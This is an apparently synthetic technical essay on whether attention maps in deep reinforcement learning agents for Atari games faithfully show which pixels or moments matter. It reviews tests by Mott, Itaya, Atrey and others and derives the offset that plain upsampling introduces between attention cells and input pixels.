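# Attention-based explanation in deep reinforcement learning and the mismatch between attention weights and input locations

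## Attention, feature maps and critical moments in deep reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions, and people cannot tell why by reading its parameters. Some of these networks contain an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some parts of the network's data than to others. Researchers often display the weights as an explanation, either as a bright patch over the game screen or as a ranking of the moments in a game. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counted fifteen works that explain agents with attention maps over images.

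The weights, however, belong to positions inside the network that do not correspond exactly to pixels or frames. Whether this mismatch also explains why attention does badly at identifying decisive moments is a separate question, and stating it precisely requires some technical setup.

### Agent, episode and return

Our example is the Atari game Pong, in which the agent and the game's own program each move a paddle on opposite sides of the screen, and whoever misses the ball loses the point. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $s^{(t)}$ (here a video frame), takes an action $a^{(t)}$ and collects a reward $r^{(t)}$. Its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. One frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so many agents take several consecutive frames, called a frame stack, as one input.

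An episode is one run of play from a starting state to an end. The return is the total reward of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$y = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r^{(t)}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1$$

Suppose the agent wins a point at step 150 and gets a reward of 1, its only reward so far, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The return is $0.99^{150}$, or about 0.22. We can't tell from this number which of the roughly 150 decisions mattered. Most of them probably didn't, because the paddle can move a little while the ball travels away from the agent without affecting who wins the point.

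A critical time point is a step whose state or action strongly affects the return. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) give two examples from Pong using *EDGE*, their method for ranking the steps of an episode. In an episode the agent won, EDGE marked the steps at which the paddle hit the ball off the side wall into a corner, where the opponent could barely reach it. In an episode the agent lost, EDGE marked the last few steps, when the paddle was out of position.

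### From a frame to a feature map

A convolutional network processes a frame through a small window. At each placement of the window, the network multiplies the pixels inside it by a set of learned numbers, called a filter, and adds up the products. It does this with several filters, and the resulting sums form a list called a feature vector. The window then moves by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride. The vectors from all the placements form a grid called the feature map, and each position in the grid is a cell. The next layer applies the same procedure to this grid, so its stride is counted in cells instead of pixels.

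The supplement to *EDGE* describes a network of this kind for Pong frames of 80 by 80 pixels. It has four layers, each with a window three wide and a stride of two. If the network doesn't pad the borders, the grid shrinks from 80 positions a side to 39, 19, 9 and finally 4, leaving 16 cells to represent 6,400 pixels.

One step sideways in the last grid corresponds to 16 pixels in the frame. But each cell depends on a wider patch of the frame, called its receptive field, because each layer combines neighbouring cells from the layer below. The receptive field grows with each layer, from 3 pixels across to 7, 15 and finally 31. The receptive fields of neighbouring cells in the last grid overlap by 15 pixels, so the ball can fall within several of them at once.

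### What an attention weight is

The usual form, soft attention, takes feature vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and replaces them with a weighted average. A learned function gives each vector a score, $e_i = f(h_i, q)$, where $q$ stands for whatever else the network uses to decide, such as its memory of earlier frames. An operation called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the weights determine how much each vector contributes:

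$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights. An attention weight is therefore a share of a fixed total and does not indicate how high the scores were overall.

The formula does not specify what the vectors represent. In one kind of agent, they are the cells of a single frame's feature map. The weights then form a small grid, the attention map, which researchers enlarge (upsample) to the size of the frame and lay over it. In another kind of model, there is one vector per time step, and the softmax is taken over the time steps of the episode. Both produce "attention weights", but a large weight marks a region of a frame in the first case and a moment in the episode in the second.

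### Why this action, and why this result

Someone may want to know which parts of a frame led to the agent's action, or which time steps of a finished episode decided the return. Guo and colleagues built their paper on the distinction between these two questions, arguing that earlier methods explained only single actions and so gave little help in finding out why an agent loses.

In a survey, Saulières counted 90 works that explain individual actions and only 13 that explain sequences of actions. Saulières suggests this may be because researchers borrowed their tools from work on classifiers, where the thing to explain is either a single decision or the whole model.

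An answer to one request can be useless for the other. For example, in a frame where the ball has just left the agent's paddle, the agent's next move may depend almost entirely on the pixels around the ball. A map that marks those pixels would correctly explain the action, even though the move may have no effect on who wins the point.

Either kind of explanation can also look right but be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually influenced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. Evaluation schemes for explanations in machine learning make the same distinction. One that Saulières reports separates fidelity, the match between the explanation and the model's decision process, from persuasibility, the user's satisfaction. If a Pong agent had learned to infer the ball's course from the opponent's paddle, which follows the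 ball, a heat map centred on the ball would convince most viewers, since people watch the ball, but it would misrepresent what the agent relied on.

Explaining the return adds a further complication, because researchers often train a second network to predict the return from a recorded episode and then explain that network. The supplement to *EDGE* therefore measures both whether the second network's prediction depends on the steps marked as important and whether those steps matter to the agent in the game. The second measurement uses an action-perturbation test, which replaces the agent's actions at those steps with random ones and records how much reward is lost. An explanation could pass the first test and fail the second, because a frame can be excellent evidence of who will win even if the game was decided at another moment.

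### The claim of 2023 and its support

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns a mask over the frames of a video. In the related work section, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues explain that they did not simply use attention because it typically operates on feature space (the vectors inside the network), where "the spatial correspondence is not aligned with the input space". They conclude that it is therefore "challenging to directly threshold attention values to identify critical temporal points", where thresholding means keeping every time step whose weight exceeds a chosen value.

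Liu and colleagues draw a conclusion about time from a premise about space. If an attention map puts its bright patch 10 pixels to the left of the ball, the patch is in the wrong place but still in the right frame. They do not supply the further step needed to get from a displaced patch to a wrong ranking of frames.

The systems the passage cites widen the gap. An agent by Mott and colleagues from 2019 applies attention to a grid of image features, while two sequence models, the Decision Transformer and a model by Janner and colleagues, apply it along a recorded trajectory. A shift between grid cells and pixels is at most an indirect problem for weights along a trajectory.

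The main text also contains no experiment that isolates the claim. Such an experiment would keep the agent and the ranking rule fixed, change only how well the cells line up with the input, and check whether the ranking of time steps improves. The only attention result in the main text is a baseline that Liu and colleagues took from the *EDGE* paper, and it compares whole methods. This is not unusual in the field. Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning in the survey by Saulières, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another such method. The claim is also a motivating sentence in a related-work section, where readers would not usually expect an ablation, but without one it rests on its two citations.

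The first paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), studies a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and another kind that generates images. Neither is a reinforcement learning agent, and the paper does not examine attention weights. It examines single units, each of which is one filter and its responses across the grid. Bau, Zhu and colleagues distinguish this from heat maps, which they say show where a network looks rather than what it is looking for.

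Their procedure assumes that positions in a feature map align with positions in the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 512 units in the classifier's last convolutional layer produces a map of 14 by 14 cells. Bau and colleagues enlarged each map by bilinear upsampling, which blends neighbouring values, and kept the positions where the unit's response was in its top 1%. They then compared this region with object outlines from a separate segmentation model. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over all test images. One unit matched aeroplanes with a score of 9.0%, although the training labels included no aeroplanes.

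The cut at 1% fixes the size of the marked region whatever area the aeroplanes occupy, and the segmentation model makes errors of its own, so 9.0% does not measure how badly the cells line up with the pixels. A high score would not prove good alignment either. Suppose one photograph in a hundred shows an aeroplane, and the aeroplane fills a third of it. A unit that responds over the whole of every aeroplane photograph and nowhere else would score 33%, although it carries no information about position within an image.

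The paper's best evidence on alignment comes from the image generator, and it is evidence against the claim. Bau and colleagues forced on 20 units associated with doors at chosen positions in a layer with a grid of only 8 by 8 cells. Where a door appeared in the finished picture depended on where they had activated the units. So even a very coarse grid can keep a usable correspondence with image positions, at least in a network that runs from features to pixels. The surroundings also mattered, since forcing the units on over a building usually produced a door, but doing so over trees or sky almost never did. At most, the paper supports Liu and colleagues on the modest point that units deep in a network respond to things like doors and aeroplanes, not to fixed patterns of pixels.

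The second citation, *EDGE*, does object to attention, but for another reason. Guo and colleagues consider models of the form $g(\theta(x) \odot x)$, in which $\theta$ assigns weights to the steps of an episode and $g$ predicts the final reward from the weighted steps. Drawing on earlier studies, they argue that the weights from $\theta$ do not faithfully reflect what $g$ has learned about the importance of each step. This argument would hold even if every cell lined up perfectly with the frame, so it supports Liu and colleagues' conclusion but not their explanation for it.

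Three things need checking before the explanation can be accepted. The first is which pixels an enlarged attention map should mark when a cell's weight is high. This can mostly be calculated from window sizes, strides and borders. The second is what the cell contains. A cell can sit directly over the ball but hold a vector that depends largely on the opponent's paddle, or on an earlier frame in the stack, and then a correctly placed patch still misleads. The third is whether a cell's weight can rank moments at all. Even if each cell contained information only from the pixels directly under it, someone would still have to show that a high weight at step 120 and a low one at step 40 mean that step 120 did more to decide the point.

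## How an attention agent produces its map, and what tests of the map have shown

One of the systems that Liu and colleagues cite is an Atari agent from DeepMind. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) trained the agent on 57 games and built it so that the current frame can affect the choice of action only through the attention weights. This restriction makes the agent a favourable case for reading attention as an explanation.

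### One time step in the agent

The frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, with three colour values per pixel. Two convolutional layers process it, the first with a window of 8 by 8 pixels and a stride of 4, the second with a window of 4 by 4 cells and a stride of 2. The main text mentions three layers, but the two in the appendix are enough to give the reported grid size. Their output goes into a ConvLSTM, a layer that keeps a memory of earlier frames at every position and outputs a grid of 27 by 20 cells with 128 numbers in each. The 540 cells therefore represent 33,600 pixels, and one step on the grid is about 8 pixels in the frame.

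The agent splits each cell's 128 numbers into a key of 8 numbers, which helps determine the cell's weight, and a value of 120 numbers, which is what the cell passes on. It then appends the same 64 numbers to both. These extra numbers, called the spatial basis, encode the cell's position and stay the same for every frame. Each is a product of two waves, one running down the grid and one across it, for example

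$$S_{i,j,(u,v)} = \cos(\pi u i/h)\,\cos(\pi v j/w)$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the cell's row and column, $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the grid, and $u$ and $v$ set the frequencies. The agent needs them because it is about to add the cells together, and a sum comes out the same in any order. Without the position numbers, an enemy on the left of the screen would give almost the same total as an identical enemy on the right.

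The weights come from comparing each key with a query. A separate recurrent network, an LSTM, chooses the agent's actions. Its internal state from the previous time step passes through a small network that outputs four queries of 72 numbers each, to match the 8 + 64 numbers of an extended key. With $K$ for the extended keys and $V$ for the extended values, the agent computes for each query $q$

$$\tilde A_{i,j} = \sum_l q_l K_{i,j,l}, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde A), \qquad a_c = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j} V_{i,j,c}$$

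A cell scores high if its key matches the query. A softmax turns the 540 scores into the attention map $A$, and the answer $a$ is the average of the values weighted by $A$. Mott and colleagues call each query, with its map and answer, an attention head.

Each answer has 184 numbers, so the four heads together pass on 736 numbers instead of the 99,360 in the extended value grid. The agent feeds the answers into the LSTM along with the queries, its last action and its last reward. The LSTM's output yields a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The agent repeats the chosen action for four frames and does not receive the frames in between.

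A query has a content part and a position part, so a bright patch on the map can mean two different things. If the position part is zero, the weight goes to whatever matches the content, such as anything resembling a ghost, and the position numbers in the answer indicate where it was. If the content part is zero, the weight goes to a fixed place on the screen, even if nothing is there. Most queries can mix the two. Mott and colleagues coloured their maps by which part contributed more. In the driving game Enduro, they found one head that mostly followed the player's car and the score by content, and another that mostly marked the stretch of road ahead by position.

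The agent scored well despite the restriction, with a median of 407.1% over the 57 games on a scale where 100% is human performance. A deeper network without attention had a median of 284.5%. The maps therefore describe an agent that plays well, unlike those of some other attention agents.

### From the grid to a picture

Mott and colleagues displayed each map by alpha blending it over the original frame, which leaves the frame bright where the weight is high and darkens it elsewhere. To do this, they had to enlarge the grid about eightfold in each direction. Enlarging it can shift the bright patch away from the pixels it corresponds to, and the paper does not specify how they did it.

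*Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues, 2015) described an earlier agent with a more careful method for drawing the map. The agent reduced each frame of 84 by 84 pixels to a 7 by 7 grid and applied a softmax over the 49 cells, again with scores that depended on the previous state of an LSTM. To draw the map, Sorokin and colleagues filled 256 small grids with the attention weights and enlarged them through layers with the same structure as the agent's convolutional network. The drawn patch therefore depends on the network's windows and strides, which plain resizing ignores. They did not compare this method with plain resizing or test the maps in any other way.

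Their pictures include a sequence from Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The attention follows the ball, but an agent's attention can track the ball while the agent still plays badly. The best average score of this type of agent in Breakout was 11, against 241 for the standard agent without attention or memory. Training the LSTM on longer sequences helped somewhat but did not close the gap. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the attention agent did far better than the standard one, scoring 7,263 against 1,284.

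Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used masks instead of a weighted average. After a shared set of convolutional layers and a ConvLSTM, their network divides into a policy branch, which chooses the action, and a value branch, which estimates future reward. Each branch computes its own feature map $F$ and its own mask $M$, and multiplies them cell by cell:

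$$F'_p = F_p \cdot M_p, \qquad F'_v = F_v \cdot M_v$$

Each mask value comes from a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Unlike softmax weights, the values do not have to sum to 1, so a mask can be bright everywhere or dark everywhere. The network does not add the cells together, so the layers after the mask still receive the full grid. The viewer gets two pictures per frame, one for the action and one for the expected reward.

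### Adding objects and blurring pixels

Mott and colleagues checked their maps in three ways. First, they pasted a fish into the frames of Seaquest, where fish are enemies. They placed it on the left of the screen at the start of an episode, where no fish ever appeared in training. The attention map highlighted the fish, and the submarine moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the frames, not in the game itself, so the shot could not destroy it, and the submarine turned back and fired again. A reviewer called this test "extremely convincing" in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019).

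The agent's reaction to the pasted fish is convincing evidence against the worry that it had memorised a fixed sequence of moves and the map merely accompanied them. It is weaker evidence about the map, because the fish changed both the attention and the action, and any agent that shoots at fish would have reacted, whether or not its map was accurate. Testing whether the bright cells carried the information would require setting the weights on the fish to zero and seeing whether the submarine still fired. The paper also shows only one sequence and does not report how often the agent reacted. Seaquest is a slightly awkward choice for a single example, because the same design scored 546.5% there in the main results and 28.2% in a comparison elsewhere in the paper, so two trained copies may behave quite differently.

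Itaya and colleagues ran a similar test. When they restored a fish that the agent had just destroyed, both masks marked it and the agent attacked again. They also pasted a full oxygen gauge over a nearly empty one while the submarine was rising for air. The policy mask stopped marking the gauge in the next frame, but the submarine kept rising for two frames before it dived. The value mask changed at about the time the submarine dived. Itaya and colleagues conclude that the policy mask shows what contributes to the current action. For those two frames, however, the submarine still behaved as if the oxygen were low, although the policy mask no longer marked the gauge. The ConvLSTM's memory of the old gauge could explain this, and the mask would not show that memory.

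The second check by Mott and colleagues compared the map with a measurement on the pixels themselves. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, had introduced a saliency map for Atari agents that does not need an attention mechanism. It blurs a small spot of the frame and measures how much the agent's output changes. If $X'_{i,j}$ is the frame blurred around pixel $(i,j)$, the saliency of that pixel for the policy is

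$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(X'_{i,j}) - \pi(X) \rVert^2$$

and the same formula with the estimate of future reward in place of $\pi$ gives a second map. Mott and colleagues ran their agent for more than 200 normal frames and then fed it the last frame repeatedly, each time with the blur in a different place.

In Mott and colleagues' example from Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game with ghosts, blurring changed the policy most around the player, where one attention head also placed its weight. Blurring changed the estimate of future reward most along the paths ahead, which another head marked. This is the only test in the paper that could detect a displaced map, because it measures the influence of pixels directly. But they judged the match by eye and report no correlation or distance. The blur covers a small area rather than a single pixel, and one cell corresponds to about 8 pixels, so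 an offset of one cell could easily go unnoticed.

### Switching off the low weights

The third check is the most quantitative, and it acts on the weights. For a chosen fraction $t$, Mott and colleagues set every weight below $t$ times the largest weight in the map to zero:

$$\tilde{\mathcal A}_{i,j}(t) = \begin{cases} A_{i,j} & \text{if } A_{i,j} \ge t \cdot \max_{i,j} A_{i,j} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

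They then divided the remaining weights by their sum, so that they again added up to one, and let the trained agent play. If the largest weight is 0.30 and $t$ is 0.1, every cell with a weight under 0.03 drops out. They ran this test because an agent could collect useful information from hundreds of cells that look dark in the picture. In a map of 540 cells, 500 cells with weights of 0.001 would look black but together hold half of the total weight.

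At $t = 0.1$, the agent scored 88% of its normal score in Breakout, 89% in Ms. Pac-Man, 116% in Seaquest and 98% in Space Invaders. Mott and colleagues conclude that performance does not degrade up to this value of $t$, and that looking at the map reliably shows what information the agent uses.

The scores are averages over 15 runs, with uncertainties of 11 to 29 percentage points, so they are consistent with no loss but also with a loss of a fifth in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man. How demanding the test is also depends on how a head distributes its weight. The paper reports that some heads concentrate their weight in a few cells while others spread it widely. If a head's weights all lie within a factor of ten of each other, the cut at 0.1 removes nothing, and an unchanged score provides no information about that head. Mott and colleagues do not report what share of the total weight the cut removed.

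Even if we accept the result, it establishes only which cells the agent reads, not which pixels those cells describe, because the test never compares the map with the frame. If Mott and colleagues had accidentally drawn every map mirrored from left to right, the agent would have played the same games and earned the same scores. The test would also miss a smaller error. Suppose the cell under the ball has a low weight and its neighbour, which also contains information about the ball, has a high one. The agent plays just as well after the cut, and a viewer concludes that it was watching the space beside the ball.

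The cut also compares cells only within the same frame, so it provides no evidence about whether the weights can rank time steps.

Itaya and colleagues intervened on the weights more drastically by replacing the policy mask $M$ with $1 - M$, which reversed what the network kept and what it suppressed. The agent with both masks had the following mean scores over 100 episodes.

| Game | Normal mask | Inverted mask | Random actions |
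|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 |

The collapse under the inverted mask shows that the mask matters to the network, but it is poor evidence that the bright regions are the right explanation. If a mask has 0.9 on a fish and 0.1 on the water around it, inverting it weakens the signal from the fish ninefold and strengthens the signal from the water ninefold. The later layers have never received anything like that in training. They might fail just as badly with a randomly scrambled or shifted mask, but Itaya and colleagues did not run that control. The threshold test has less of this problem because it leaves the largest weights in nearly their normal proportions. The mask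 also lies on a feature map, so mirroring the drawn picture would not have changed this table either.

### From a map to a claim about behaviour

Even a perfectly aligned map shows only locations in the input, but people who publish such maps usually also make claims about what the agent has learned. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often such claims are tested. In a pool of 90 papers, it found 46 claims about Atari agents, from 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps of some kind. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and 3 came with an experiment to test it.

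Nine of the claims rested on attention maps, five from Mott and colleagues and four from work on another attention agent. By Atrey and colleagues' count, no experiment supported any of the nine. The count is a little harsh on Mott and colleagues because it leaves out their fish test but includes a similar test from another paper, in which researchers added a pellet to a maze. However, the fish test supports the general claim that the agent reacts to what it attends to, while the listed claims are about specific strategies.

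Atrey and colleagues proposed a fixed form for such claims, which makes them easier to refute. Each claim states that a set of objects is salient, that the agent has therefore learned a certain representation, and that this representation results in a certain behaviour. They tested three claims of this form using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher change the game state, for example by moving a row of bricks, and then draws a consistent frame. Blurring a spot, by contrast, produces a frame that the game could never show, and the network's reaction to it may have little to do with normal play. They measured the average saliency in a box around each object. The agents were ordinary networks without attention or memory, and the maps came from blurring, from gradients (how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel) and from painting over whole objects.

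The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. A tunnel is a gap through the bricks that lets the ball reach the top, where it can knock out many bricks in a row, and saliency maps often highlight it. If the agent recognised tunnels, the saliency should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less salient when they moved the bricks left and more salient when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not make the saliency follow the tunnel. The agent's output depended on something in that part of the screen, but the idea that it was responding to a tunnel came from the viewer.

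The second claim was that an agent playing the maze game Amidar might use the displayed score, which is often as salient as the player's own figure, to tell where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, for instance by freezing it or setting it to random numbers. All four lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the saliency on the score stayed close to normal. The correlation between the change in object saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so saliency accounted for less than 8% of the variation. (Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant in the main text, but their appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are small either way.) The map correctly marked something the agent relied on, but was almost no help in predicting the effect of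 changing it.

In the third case, enemies in Amidar seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to look out for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, object saliency had no consistent relation to distance. Saliency from the blurring method had a weak relation in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or farther, this relation largely disappeared, which suggests that distance had not caused the changes in saliency.

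None of these experiments used an attention agent, so they do not refute any attention map. Attention maps also have an advantage over the other maps, because their weights multiply the values on their way to the policy. But inferring "the agent has learned this strategy" from "this place has a high weight" is still a problem, since viewers make this inference in the same way whatever produced the map.

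### What a trip-wire claim would need

Some of the strategies that Mott and colleagues describe are "trip-wires". In Space Invaders, two spots of attention follow the player's ship, one on each side, and when a bullet crosses one, the ship moves the other way. In Breakout, attention spreads around the ball and then narrows to a line, and when the ball crosses the line, the paddle moves. Atrey and colleagues list both among the untested claims.

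The observation may well be accurate, but the explanation could still be wrong. A ship has to dodge when a bullet gets close, regardless of attention. If attention also tends to settle near the ship, bullets will cross the bright spot shortly before the ship moves, whether or not the crossing triggers the move. The same problem arose with the enemies in Amidar, where two things varied together on screen but neither caused the other.

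Two experiments would separate these possibilities. One is to send bullets towards the ship on parallel paths, some through the bright spot and some just outside it, and compare when the ship dodges. The other is to set the weights in the bright spot to zero as a bullet crosses it, whereas the threshold test zeroed the low weights. If the ship still dodges in time, that spot was not the trip-wire, or at least not the only one, since another of the four heads may have picked up the bullet. Atrey and colleagues warn that their approach does not work well for repeated interventions on agents with memory, and Mott and colleagues' agent has memory in its visual layers and its LSTM. Each trial would therefore need to start from the same saved state.

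Even a positive result would leave the wire's position uncertain, because a bullet can enter a cell's receptive field and change the cell's contents before it reaches the drawn line.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later work tends to repeat the critique by Atrey and colleagues more than dispute it. Saulières refers readers to it for a detailed analysis of saliency maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the maps as mainly an exploratory tool so far and proposes tracking them quantitatively during training. This would make comparisons between agents less subjective but would not by itself test what a map means.

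Researchers still judge attention maps by eye. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents an agent called STICA, which represents a scene as a set of objects and applies attention to those objects instead of a grid. The researchers drew each object's average weight over the region of the frame that the object covers, and observed that the part of the network that estimates future reward attended only to the rewarding target. This method largely avoids enlarging a coarse grid. They also compared the maps with those from versions of the agent that lacked one component, which provides more evidence than a single map. But the conclusion that the attention selects the causally relevant objects rests on how the maps look.

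*STAR* (2026) provides a more direct test, from robotics. It presents a method for steering a robot-control model by altering its hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. The researchers compared the attention from the model's action layers to the image with and without the alteration, keeping the input the same. The maps looked alike at all three layers they displayed, and the share of attention on the object the robot was supposed to handle hardly changed. Attention maps can therefore fail to show a deliberate change in the computation. In that model, information can bypass the attention weights being mapped, which is not possible in the agent of Mott and colleagues. But that agent has a milder version of the problem, because the answer depends on the values as much as on the weights, and the map shows only the weights.

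Conversely, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers policies with attention over graphs, warns that markedly different attention distributions can give the same prediction. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, one head has 540 weights. Its answer consists of 184 weighted sums, and the weights must add up to one, so keeping the answer the same places 185 conditions on the weights. That leaves at least 355 independent directions in which the weights could change without changing the answer. If the weight is spread widely, some of these alternative maps would look quite different. There is usually much less room for change when nearly all the weight sits in one cell, because no weight can fall below zero. This is another reason to trust a sharp map more than a diffuse one.

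None of these tests used an agent whose real reasons were known in advance. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) make this criticism of saliency for Atari agents in general. They note that Greydanus and colleagues could verify their maps in only one case, where they had inserted the decisive feature into the game themselves. Maier and colleagues therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a differentiable program that exactly reproduces the screens and memory of 64 games. Researchers can now check an explanation method against a mechanism they fully know, which Maier and colleagues demonstrate on the path from the joystick to the screen. Because that mechanism belongs to the console, it can show which bytes of memory put a bullet on the screen, but not how a trained agent responds to the bullet.

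## Why a map enlarged to the size of the frame marks the wrong pixels

When researchers stretch an attention map 7 cells wide over a frame 84 pixels wide, each cell becomes a block 12 pixels wide. But a cell's receptive field is usually much wider than its block, and neighbouring receptive fields overlap. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting displacement between the map and the pixels. The paper doesn't derive the formula, but the derivation takes only a few steps.

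### Deriving the displacement

Take one row of a frame $W$ pixels wide, and a layer with window $L$ and stride $S$ that does not pad the borders. The first window covers the pixels from 0 to $L$, and each later window starts $S$ pixels further on. The last one ends at $W$, so the number of cells is

$$N = \frac{W-L}{S} + 1$$

If we number the cells from $m = 0$, the receptive field of cell $m$ runs from $mS$ to $mS + L$. Enlarging the map divides the frame equally among the cells, so each block has the width

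$$\frac{W}{N} = \frac{S}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}$$

and block $m$ starts at $m$ times this width.

Now take a pixel at a distance $l_x$ from the left end of the receptive field, and match it with the point that lies the same fraction of the way across the block. The pixel is at $mS + l_x$ and the matching point is at $(m + l_x/L)\,W/N$. Subtracting the second from the first gives Pham and Cangelosi's formula:

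$$D_x = mS\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}\right) + l_x\left(1 - \frac{S}{L}\,\frac{1}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}\right)$$

The vertical displacement has the same form, with the frame's height in place of $W$. If $S = L$, both brackets are zero and so is the displacement, because the windows then lie edge to edge, as the blocks do. For a network with several layers, $L$ and $S$ are the receptive field and stride of the whole stack, which are equal only if the windows lie edge to edge in every layer.

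The formula mixes an error of position with a difference in width. To get the error of position alone, set $l_x = L/2$, which compares the centre of the receptive field with the centre of the block:

$$D_{\text{centre}} = \frac{L-S}{2}\left(1 - \frac{2m+1}{N}\right)$$

This offset is zero in the middle of the frame and grows steadily towards the edges. It is always outward, because plain enlargement draws each cell too far from the middle. The rest of $D_x$ comes from the block being narrower than the receptive field. Each cell has only one weight, so a block contains no detail that could be misplaced.

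The offset depends only on the layer sizes and the cell's position in the grid, so each cell has the same offset in every frame. Nothing in Pham and Cangelosi's formula is random, although they describe "random shifts" in the maps of an ordinary convolutional network. Because the offset arises only when the map is drawn, it doesn't change any ranking of time steps.

### The standard Atari network

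Many later Atari agents followed the design of DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015. Its input is a stack of four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) lists DQN's three convolutional layers. The code for the same layers in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no padding and produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells.

The combined stride is the product of the strides. For the receptive field, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula in which each layer adds its window size minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers. For DQN, this is $1 + 7 + 3 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 8 = 36$ pixels. The calculation gives these values after each layer, with all widths and offsets in pixels:

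| Layer | Window, stride | Cells per side | Combined stride | Receptive field | Block width | Offset at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 4 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4, 2 | 9 | 8 | 20 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 7 | 8 | 36 | 12 | 12 |

The third layer has a stride of 1, so it doesn't change the spacing of the cells, but it more than doubles the offset. It widens every receptive field by 16 pixels and removes a cell at each end of the row, so enlarging the map to fill the frame stretches the remaining cells further.

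In the final grid, the four columns from the left edge to the middle are as follows. The other three mirror them.

| Column $m$ | Receptive field | Its centre | Drawn block | Its centre | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–36 | 18 | 0–12 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 8–44 | 26 | 12–24 | 18 | 8 |
| 2 | 16–52 | 34 | 24–36 | 30 | 4 |
| 3 | 24–60 | 42 | 36–48 | 42 | 0 |

The 84 by 84 frame is a shrunken copy of a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, so an offset of 12 pixels in the frame is about 23 pixels horizontally or 30 pixels vertically on the screen.

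A coarser grid does not necessarily have a larger offset. The Pong network from the *EDGE* supplement has only 4 cells per side, each enlarged to a block 20 pixels wide. But its receptive fields overlap by 15 pixels, compared with 28 in DQN, and its offset at the edges is only about 6 pixels.

Every DQN block lies inside its cell's receptive field, so the enlarged map marks only pixels that can affect the cell. However, it leaves out most of them, because a block covers 2% of the frame and the receptive field covers 18%. At the edge of the frame, the block also sits at the end of the receptive field.

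One pixel can feed into many cells, and the set of those cells is its projective field, a term that *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) defines for neurons in general. In DQN, a pixel in the middle of the frame feeds into 25 of the 49 cells, spread over 5 columns and 5 rows, while a pixel in the corner feeds into only one. When the ball is in the middle of the screen, an agent can read it from any of 25 cells, whose blocks together cover about half the frame. If it reads the ball from the leftmost of these columns, the bright block is 24 pixels to the left of the ball.

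### Drawing each weight where its cell was centred

The offset is easy to remove by placing each weight at the centre of its receptive field and interpolating between these points, rather than stretching the grid to the edges of the frame. In DQN, this puts the columns at 18, 26, 34 and so on up to 66. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a formula for the centres in any stack of layers, including padded ones.

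*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) corrected for this offset for single units in image classifiers. It compared each unit's enlarged response with labels for individual pixels, so a misplaced map would have distorted the scores. The correction works the same way for attention weights, and it was eight years old when Pham and Cangelosi wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to address and solve the spatial problem in attention models for images. Their claim may hold for the agent they built, which uses windows that don't overlap.

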